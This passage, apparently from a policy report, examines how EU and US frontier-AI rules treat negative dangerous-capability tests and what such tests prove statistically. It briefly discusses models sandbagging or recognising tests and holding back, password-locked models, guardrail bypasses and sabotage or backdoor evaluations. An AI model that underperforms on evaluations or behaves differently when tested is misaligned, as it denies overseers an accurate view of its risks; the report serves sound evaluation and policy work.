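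The code also requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation in their tests, match the resources that people misusing the model could realistically use, and minimise the risk that the model is sandbagging. If the hacking model's 520 failures came from trying only a few simple prompts, the tests would not meet these conditions. With strong elicitation and an adequate margin, the same failures could support a finding that the cyberattack risk is acceptable, although the developer would still have to assess the other risks.

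Developers who sign the code commit to releasing a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. A lack of evidence should therefore stop a release, because the developer could not justify that finding. But the developer makes the finding itself and does not have to wait for approval. It sends the EU's AI Office a report with its reasons, normally by the time the model goes on sale. This process resembles registration under REACH.

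The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mostly matter after release, and are weaker for models that anyone can download.

Developers can also rely on evidence from an older model. The code treats a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks than a model already judged acceptable, and if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. The developer must also know of no difference in the model's design, abilities or safeguards that could increase the risk. If these conditions are met, the developer can skip the independent external evaluation that the code would otherwise require for that risk.

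This saves work on minor updates, but if weak elicitation led the developer to clear the older model by mistake, a newer model with the same hidden ability could match its benchmark scores and be cleared too. Lightweight benchmarks are unlikely to reveal the ability, because they involve less elicitation than the original evaluation.

### Having outsiders check the work

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California and New York laws with Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and also covers safety frameworks and incident reporting. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), identifies SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. A negative result from an evaluation that followed the developer's framework could satisfy this law too. If evidence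 were missing, the auditor and the state would have to pursue it, and the gap would not automatically block a release.

How much an audit adds depends on what the auditor checks. Suppose the hacking model's developer promised to run 520 tasks, ran them and reported the results honestly. The developer would pass an audit that checked only whether it kept its promises, even if the testers had made little effort to draw out the model's abilities. An auditor who also checked whether the procedures were adequate would ask whether the tasks would have exposed a dangerous model.

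The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for both kinds of check. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). As introduced, it would require a developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years to publish a safety framework. The developer would also have to hire an auditor each year to check that it complied, and the auditor could have no financial ties to the developer.

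Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period face a further assessment. An independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, judges whether the company's framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The standard requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

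In principle a verifier could calculate this. If a model would save 20 lives a year, and the only catastrophe it might cause would kill 10,000 people, the benefits outweigh the risk only if the yearly probability of the catastrophe is below 1 in 500. The 520 failures only limit the model's likely success rate at one kind of task. To estimate the probability of the catastrophe, a verifier would also need to know how many people would attempt an attack and how often success at the tasks would mean success in reality. A verifier would allow a more useful model more risk, so two models with identical test results could receive different verdicts.

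The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI models that includes frontier models. A test that gets a model to repeat a textbook therefore does not reveal a relevant risk. A developer cannot use this exception by pointing to a rival AI model that gives the same answer.

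Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified fail to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. A verifier can also lose its licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. The bill does not list excessive caution as a ground for revocation.

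Before granting a licence, the department must find that every part of the verifier's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the standard. If read strictly, this requirement may be impossible to meet with current methods. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article on the bill's June draft, concedes that the necessary tests do not exist yet, and gives this as a reason to license private verifiers instead of funding the government to run tests. Under that draft, if a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. A verifier that only lacked enough evidence would not have made such a finding.

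The bill applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the Commerce Department may raise but not lower. If developers find ways to build dangerous models with less computation, the bill would not cover those models, whatever their test results.

### Making the government prove danger

The June draft, called the Great American AI Act, would have overridden for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the override made it harmful on balance as written. A lenient federal law can reduce safety requirements overall if it displaces stricter state laws.

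Critics made a similar complaint about a draft law that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated to lawmakers. Politico published the draft in October 2026. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the draft would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk above thresholds similar to those in SB 53.

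The Commerce Department would find it hard to block a model under Anthropic's draft bill, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

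Suppose the Commerce Department suspects that the hacking model failed its 520 tasks only because the developer tested it poorly. Under this draft, showing that the tests were poor would not be enough, because weak evidence of safety is not evidence of imminent danger. The department would need to get the model to demonstrate the ability or find another positive reason to expect an attack. In the Pfizer case, by contrast, the Council of the EU could act on incomplete evidence.

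The draft also lets evaluators certify themselves and gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock, who also wrote the analysis of the June draft, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim does praise the draft's provisions on company security and for handling models that escape containment or automate AI research. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the language overriding state laws.

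Senate negotiators have considered a middle course. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports on a proposal to make companies responsible for designing safe AI products, with a role for the federal courts. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the proposal would combine this duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws. The 520 failures would help a company meet the duty of care if a reasonable developer would have relied on them. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, attribute the bill to senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar and report that by 9 October it still appeared to be a long way from a deal.

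### Requiring approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Independent verification organisations would carry out the evaluations. A developer with no evidence would have no basis for approval, so its model would stay off the market.

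Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer but doesn't settle how much proof is enough. A regulator could approve the hacking model based on the 520 failures alone, or it could also ask for a positive control, evidence about elicitation and a wide safety margin. An undemanding regulator could allow the release of a larger number of dangerous models under a licensing law than a well-informed regulator would under a law that required the regulator to prove danger.

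In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal safety evaluation programme before anyone could use their models in interstate or foreign commerce, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). If a law requires only participation, a developer can comply by submitting to the tests, whatever the results. To put the burden of proof on developers, a law must also make release depend on those results.

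The other recent proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills, partly because it would also let the government limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities.

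Government evaluators would have less reason than a company's own staff to stop looking once a model had failed to show a dangerous capability in a few tests. They would still face an elicitation gap, the difference between what tests draw out of a model and what it can do. If they found no dangerous capability, that result would need the same supporting evidence as one from the developer.

The SAFE AI Act divides the burden of proof between the government and AI companies. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", which requires the government to identify a danger. Maloy says that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

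The safety standards would determine how much the developer has to prove. If a standard required only a fixed set of hacking tests, the 520 failures might meet it. If it required developers to show that a model gives novices no more than a small advantage, a small, inconclusive trial would not be enough, as under the FDA's 2008 guidance on diabetes drugs. Most of the measures would not apply until 18 months after the bill became law, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

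The main federal proposals stood as follows on 4 December 2026:

| Proposal | Status | Who examines the model or the developer | If evidence of safety is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated to lawmakers | Evaluators who certify themselves | Release goes ahead unless a court finds an imminent danger |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Licensed private verifiers | Release goes ahead unless the government blocks it |
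| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Depends on the safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Independent verification organisations | No approval, so no release |

The revised FRONTIER Act comes from Representative Lori Trahan, one of the original cosponsors. Obernolte has not formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues report that it contains no binding federal safety standards but, unlike the June draft, leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Any bill not passed before the current session of Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

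### Clearing releases without a statute

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, created a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. The government has still influenced releases in practice. OpenAI had planned to make GPT-5.6 available to everyone at launch, but at the government's request it started with a small group of trusted partners. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, sees this as formalising a practice of government approval.

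The Commerce Department has also used export controls. Mills reports that in June it told Anthropic that the company needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safety guardrails. In that case the government acted on a positive result, which showed that the safeguards could fail. The GPT-5.6 episode shows that a developer can satisfy the government, but it doesn't show what evidence is needed to do so.

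In August, senators asked the administration which legal authorities it would use to restrict access to models, which officials would evaluate the risks, and how any restrictions fitted with the executive order (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). By 13 October, the White House had not published the framework it was using, and Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was unclear even which models the framework covered.

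The White House has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, a deadline set by its Super Intelligence Force, which is led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. Until Congress passes such a law or the White House publishes its framework, outsiders cannot tell whether failing 520 hacking tasks would be enough to clear a model, or whether two companies with the same results would get the same decision.

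## What a run of clean tests proves statistically

The hacking model completed none of its 520 tasks. That result gives a statistical upper bound on how often the model would complete tasks of the same kind. The bound assumes that the 520 tasks are a fair sample and that the attempts are independent, so that one outcome does not make another more likely. It also applies only to the testers' methods, so more attempts with those methods would not reveal whether weak elicitation held the model back.

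### The upper bound after zero successes

If the model's true success rate is *p*, it fails all of *n* independent tasks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a 1% success rate would fail all 520 tasks only 0.5% of the time.

Statisticians conventionally look for the rate at which a clean run would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 0.57% for 520 tasks. A model with a rate of 0.57% or more would therefore produce a clean run at most one time in 20. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on how likely a high rate seemed before the test.

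The rule of three is a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of trials, which gives 0.58% here. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (2007) recommends it for drug studies with more than 30 participants in which nobody had a particular side effect. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for the side effect, how many patients they studied and for how long. If 520 patients took a drug and no doctor checked their livers, the study would record no liver damage and the rule would still give 0.58%.

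The bound can also be too pessimistic. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators' use of the rule can make side effects that nobody observed in trials look more common than they are.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) converts a failure rate into an expected number of incidents by multiplying it by the number of requests. If people sent the hacking model a million requests like the test tasks, a rate of 0.57% would produce about 5,700 successes. That is the most the bound allows, and the true number could be zero. To lower the limit to one success in a million requests, the developer would need about three million clean trials.

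By the same formula, bounding the rate below 1% takes 299 clean trials, and bounding it below 0.1% takes 2,995. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many trials.

### Why related tasks count for less

Tasks written from the same template are not independent, and Kaur corrects for this with a formula from survey sampling. If tasks come in groups of *m*, and ρ measures how strongly outcomes within a group are correlated (0 if unrelated, 1 if always the same), the effective sample size is *n* divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

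If the developer wrote its 520 tasks in 52 groups of ten, and ρ is 0.1, the effective sample is about 274. The upper bound rises to roughly 1.1%, or 11,000 successes in a million requests, so the developer can no longer rule out a rate of 1%. With 20 groups of 26, the effective sample falls to about 149 and the bound rises to 2%. These figures are approximate. For published results, Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the grouping directly.

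Drawing several responses to each prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal to four of 328 prompts. Testers drew five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Users receive individual responses, but Kaur points out that the card does not give enough information to calculate the rate per response. Likewise, an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, each based on the previous reply, has run only one trial.

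### How far a clean result should change the odds

An upper bound alone does not determine whether a regulator should allow a release. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, treats the decision as a choice between the hypothesis that the model produces harm at a high rate and the hypothesis that it does so at an acceptable rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

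Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half the high rate. With a high rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, the likelihood ratio of 520 clean trials is 0.77. A regulator who started with a 50% probability that the model is high-risk would lower it to 44%.

Kaur measures false certification as the probability that a model with a given harmful rate produces a clean run. For 520 trials and a harmful rate of 0.1%, that probability is 59%. The share of cleared models that are dangerous also depends on how many of the models developers submit are dangerous. If ten models in a hundred have a harmful rate of 0.1% and the other ninety have a rate of zero, about six of the ten will pass, along with all ninety. About 6% of the cleared models would then be dangerous, compared with 10% of those submitted.

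Kaur's rule allows release only if the odds that the model is high-risk, after testing, are no higher than 1 to *L*, where *L* is how many times worse a wrong release is than a needless delay. The test multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so the ratio must be no higher than 1 / (*L* × prior odds). If *L* is 100 and the prior odds are even, the likelihood ratio can be at most 0.01.

| High-risk success rate | Chance that a high-risk model passes 520 trials | Clean trials to bound the rate below this level | Clean trials needed if *L* = 100 and prior odds are even |
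|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 921,028 |

The numbers in the last column are about three times those in the column before it, partly because a hundredfold change in the odds is a stricter standard than 95% confidence, and partly because Kaur's acceptable model also succeeds sometimes, which makes the two hypotheses harder to tell apart. If the alternative were a model that never succeeded, about half as many trials would be enough. In that case, the conventional 95% standard would suit a regulator who started with even odds and thought a wrong release 20 times as bad as a needless delay.

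The required number of trials depends much more on the success rate that counts as dangerous than on *L*. At a dangerous rate of 1%, raising *L* from 100 to 1,000 increases the requirement from 915 trials to 1,372. Keeping *L* at 100 and lowering the dangerous rate to 0.1% increases it to 9,204. Two regulators could therefore disagree widely about how bad a catastrophe would be and still ask for samples of similar size, if they agreed on the dangerous rate.

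Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the practical limit, and the last row of the table requires more than that. The eight public test sets in Kaur's review have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Even on the largest, a model with a 0.1% rate would produce a clean run about 12% of the time. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons risk is as rare as the last row, because the rates are largely unmeasured. For hazards that might be that rare, Kaur advises developers to state that clean runs are not enough to show safety and to offer other evidence.

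Kaur's results depend on independent trials, a fixed rule for scoring answers and assumed harm rates, and they do not cover requests unlike those in the test. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the test sets represent real attacks.

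Testers can sometimes make a rare event measurable by changing the scoring rule. They might count every security flaw the hacking model finds, whether or not it exploits the flaw. The model would find flaws more often than it completed attacks, so a run in which it found none would be stronger evidence. The testers would then have to show how finding flaws relates to completing attacks.

Comparing two models' rates of harmful answers takes more trials than bounding the rate for one. A test with 520 prompts per model would detect the difference between rates of 0.5% and 1% only 23% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. This weakens the EU code's shortcut for "similarly safe or safer" models when harmful answers are that rare, because the shortcut relies partly on a new model scoring no higher than an older one on lightweight benchmarks.

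### What positive controls add

A test that reliably tells dangerous models from acceptable ones needs far fewer repetitions. Kaur's illustrative campaign draws harmful output from 90% of high-risk models and 10% of acceptable ones. Three independent clean campaigns of this kind would lower the odds that a model is high-risk by a factor of 729, well above the hundredfold standard.

Developers have to measure those two rates. For the first, they can run the whole campaign repeatedly on a positive control. If the campaign exposed the ability in 18 of 20 runs, the estimated detection rate would be 90%, but the 95% confidence interval would extend from about 68% to 99%. At 68%, three clean campaigns would lower the odds by a factor of only 22, and the model would not meet the standard.

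To estimate the second rate, developers must run the campaign on models known to be acceptable and count how often it raises an alarm. Kaur considers this rate harder to estimate. The control must also behave like the model under test. If only the tested model recognises the campaign as a test and changes its behaviour, the measured detection rate will be too high.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

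*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) shows how little a series of clean tests can reveal about a rare failure. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Two thousand runs typically produced no insecure code from either the original or the retrained model. Each model's failure rate was therefore probably below 0.15%, but the runs did not show which was lower. It took a few hundred thousand runs to confirm that the training had helped.

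They write that "zero is not a rate". One of their examples of a published zero is a study that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. If the runs were independent, that result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.11%.

ALE estimates such rates by making the failure more common. It measures how training changed the probability of each possible next word, then reverses and exaggerates that change until the model fails often enough to count. It then extrapolates from the failures at that setting to the rate in the real model. With about 1,000 labelled runs, it could estimate rates down to roughly one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

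ALE requires the word probabilities of both versions of the model, which developers have but most outsiders don't. It also works only for failures that become frequent when safety training is reversed, so it suits bad behaviour that the training has suppressed but would not uncover a hacking ability that the training had left unchanged.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small set of test queries to the much larger number that a released model receives. It estimates how likely each query is to produce a given behaviour and uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast how the risk grows with use. The forecast depends on later queries resembling those in the test set.

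### Tests that presume the danger is present

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the burden of proof on the developer by reversing the usual starting assumption, much as EFSA does for modified crops. Their one-sided test presumes that a model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold. The developer can reject that presumption only if the model succeeds so rarely that the result would be unlikely at the threshold rate.

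With a threshold of 1% and a 5% risk of error, the developer needs 299 tasks if the model completes none, 473 if it completes one and 628 if it completes two. The hacking model would still have passed if it had completed one of its 520 tasks, but not if it had completed two. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates controllers trained by trial and error, gives corresponding figures for a looser standard, 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Meeting that standard takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two.

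A short test that allows no successes will reject many acceptable models. A model with a true success rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, would fail a 299-task test 78% of the time by completing at least one task. Longer tests that allow a few successes reject acceptable models less often.

Testers can save effort by checking the results as they go. In Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential method, testers update the likelihood ratio after every task and stop when it is low enough to clear the model or high enough to reject it. This takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent.

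A regulator who wants to distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, with a 5% risk of error either way, would need 628 tasks in a fixed-length test, which allows two successes. A sequential test can clear the model after 326 clean tasks. Each success multiplies the likelihood ratio by ten, cancelling about 254 clean tasks, so the testers would have to continue. If the true rate is 0.1%, the sequential test would take roughly 400 tasks on average.

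The testers have to choose the stopping rule in advance. A developer that runs up to five batches of 299 tasks and reports only a clean one has a 22% chance of clearing a model with a 1% success rate, compared with 5% for a single batch.

Testing for several hazards creates a similar problem. If a model had ten hazardous abilities, each with a 1% success rate, and the developer ran 299 tasks for each, the chance of at least one clean run would be 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt two standard corrections to this case. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error equally among the ten tests, which raises the requirement for each hazard from 299 clean tasks to 528. The hacking model's 520 tasks would then fall just short. The Simes correction ranks the results and applies its strictest limit only to the strongest result, so it is less strict overall.

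The developer needs to correct for multiple testing if it publishes ten separate claims that an ability is absent, but not if it only uses the tests to decide on release and requires the model to pass all ten. A model with any of the hazards would then have at most a 5% chance of release, because it would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that hazard.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. The warning concerns studies that presume there is no danger, where a stricter correction makes a danger harder to report. In Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's tests, a stricter correction instead makes it harder to claim safety. They applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results came from tests too small to support the accompanying policy claims.

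### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

For some harms, the relevant measure is how much a model helps people who might sometimes succeed without it, so researchers compare a group that uses the model with a group that does not. A negative result in such a trial often means only that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes interpreting this as "no difference" as one of the most widespread mistakes in the scientific literature. The groups may be alike, or the trial may have been too small or its data too variable to reveal a difference.

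Equivalence testing separates these possibilities. Researchers first decide how large a difference in either direction would matter, which *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) calls the smallest effect size of interest. They then test two hypotheses, that the true difference is above the upper limit and that it is below the lower one. If the data reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that any difference is too small to matter. If not, the result is inconclusive, unless an ordinary test has shown a difference.

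As with modified crops, researchers can decide by checking whether a confidence interval lies entirely within the limits. They use a 90% interval instead of a 95% one because there are two tests, one for each limit, and each allows a 5% error. For a dangerous ability, only the upper limit matters, since regulators won't object if a model makes attackers less successful.

Someone still has to choose the limit. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives a fivefold increase in performance as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and recommends trials large enough to detect such an effect 95% of the time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold increase, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double.

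### What a trial with 153 novices left possible

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with dual-use laboratory work, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. Of 153 people with little laboratory experience, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that modelled parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

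The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. In absolute terms, it was 1.4 percentage points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher.

The trial is therefore compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chance of success, but also with AI lowering it. At the upper end of the interval for the difference, AI would lead to 69 extra completions for every 1,000 novices.

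Whether this counts as evidence of safety depends on the limit set for an acceptable increase. The trial rules out a fivefold increase, so it would pass an equivalence test with that limit, but it does not rule out a doubling. In absolute terms, it rules out an increase of 10 percentage points but not one of 5. When few people succeed without help, a limit in percentage points can sound stricter than it is. An increase of 10 points from a base of 6.6% would multiply the completion rate by about two and a half.

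Hong and colleagues call the trial underpowered. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people succeeded in both groups. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI gave some help. People with AI succeeded at growing cells more often (68.8% versus 55.3%), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also reached later steps more often in most parts of the work. After seeing the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI increases success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

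The result was still informative, because many people had expected AI to help much more. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the other group. A rate of 27% would have meant about 21 completions instead of four. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat after seeing the results (METR, 2026). He also warned that such trials may underestimate what a model can do in practice, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

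Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

If 6% of people completed the work with or without AI, a trial would need about 490 people in each group to have a 95% chance of ruling out an increase of 5 percentage points. That is about six times the size of the original trial. Righetti puts the cost of the original at $1.9 million and says it took a team of four more than a year. AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release.

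## Whether a failed attempt shows a missing ability

The 0.57% bound applies to how often the hacking model completes tasks when the developer's testers run it. Someone with better methods might get a higher rate, and so might the same testers if the model was holding back during the tests. The developer has to address both possibilities before it can treat the 520 failures as showing that the model lacks the ability.

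*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would lead it to do so. A prompt that tells a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because it supplies the ability.

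The 520 failures show that the hacking model did not exhibit an ability. To show that it lacks the ability, the developer would have to rule out prompts that nobody has found. Even that would only cover people who can do no more than send the model requests. Someone who downloads the model can also train it further, which might bring out an ability that no prompt would.

### From a measure of risk to a prediction

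Redwood Research divides a capability evaluation into four steps. The developer first specifies a measure of risk. For a model that writes its own company's software, this might be the number of backdoors, or hidden security holes, that it inserts each month. For the hacking model, it might be the number of corporate networks that unskilled people break into each year with the model's help. Next, the developer builds a proxy task that resembles the real activity or includes its easier parts. Testers then elicit the best performance they can on the proxy. Finally, they extrapolate from that performance to a limit on the original measure.

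If testers elicit a model's abilities poorly, that limit can be too low. Suppose 1,000 unskilled people each attempt one break-in a year, and a break-in is about as hard as one of the 520 tasks. With a success rate of at most 0.57%, they would manage no more than about six break-ins a year. If the attackers' methods raised the success rate by the same factor as the Naptime researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score, the limit would be about 80 a year.

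Developers have found it hard to say what score should count as dangerous. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) describes his team's attempts at Anthropic. A task can be trivial or impossible depending on the set-up. For example, a model may easily mislead a novice but fail to mislead an expert, and nobody knows how expert the target of a real attack would be. The team also tried to set a combined threshold for hacking, planning and social engineering, but could not defend the result.

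They then tried basing the threshold on expected deployment. They measured how often a model succeeded at sabotage in a single interaction, simulated a year of use with hundreds of thousands of interactions, and asked what rate would be tolerable. This makes the threshold easier to justify but can make it very strict. If a company expects 200,000 interactions a year and will accept one successful sabotage on average, the rate must be no higher than one in 200,000. Confirming that by direct testing would take about 600,000 trials with no successful sabotage.

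Without a threshold set in advance, a negative result is open to interpretation. Anthropic had expert teams use Claude Mythos 5.2 on biological research problems. Graders rated none of the reports above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its higher biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but asks what number would have changed it, and doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

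Extrapolation can also exaggerate a danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), performance in pre-release tests often seems to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. This overestimate could partly offset the underestimate caused by weak elicitation, but a developer could not rely on the two errors being the same size.

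### What each method of elicitation adds

Prompting takes the fewest resources of any method, and a developer can use the same helpful-only model to test many abilities. But small details in a prompt can change the answers. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists several ways to make underestimates of a model's abilities less likely: testing helpful-only versions, giving models access to tools, and making small changes to their internal numerical values.

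*Frontier Lag* notes that models that fail when asked directly and without tools often succeed with better elicitation. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, calls this general problem the "evals gap". Tools, which let a model run code, read the error message and try again, accounted for most of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement in the Naptime project.

In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to put such gains on a common scale. They expressed each improvement as the increase in training computation that would have raised the score by the same amount. Most of the techniques they examined were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a chosen kind of task, typically used less than 1% of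 the computation of the original training. Testing a model without such techniques could therefore make it look as if it had been trained with a small fraction of the computation.

Repeated attempts matter most when a model succeeds only some of the time. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos Preview a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). If its true success rate was 30%, testers who tried only twice would have had a 49% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who tried ten times would have had a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

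The Institute also counted how many of the 32 steps each model completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Partial scores like these let a developer see that a model is getting close before it completes an attack. A developer that reported only "0 of 520" would omit this information. A model that usually failed at the last step would need a much larger safety margin than one that usually failed at the first.

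Fine-tuning can remove refusals and other habits that lower a model's score. It can also teach the model something it could not do before, so the score may overstate the released model's ability, which is tolerable in an upper bound. But Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning does not show how much a model would gain from tools, from software that runs it as an agent, or from a training run large enough to teach it new abilities. Testers need to combine these methods, as an attacker could.

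### When testers can rely on prompting alone

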